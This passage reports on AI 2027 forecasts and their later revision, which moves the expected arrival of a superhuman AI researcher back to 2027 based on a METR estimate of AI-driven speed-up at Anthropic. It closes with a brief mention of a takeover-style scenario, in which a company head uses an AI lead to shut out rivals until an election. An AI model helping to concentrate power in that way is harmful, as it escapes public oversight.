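When AI 2027 appeared, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that outdoes humans, but their median estimates were somewhat later. AI 2027 also warns that the year of progress it describes could go up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Antena 3 reported that by January 2026 the authors had moved their forecasts to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence.

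These forecasts have since reversed direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

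The change follows a study of Anthropic by METR. Its researchers estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the extra speed. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario.

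Both numbers are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR also concluded that growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

The new forecast does not cover whether governments would move faster. If the superhuman researcher arrived in March 2027, five months earlier than in AI 2027, the company head in Kastner's scenario would wait 20 months for the 2028 election instead of 15. His company would have to stay ahead of its rivals, or keep them shut out, for that whole time.
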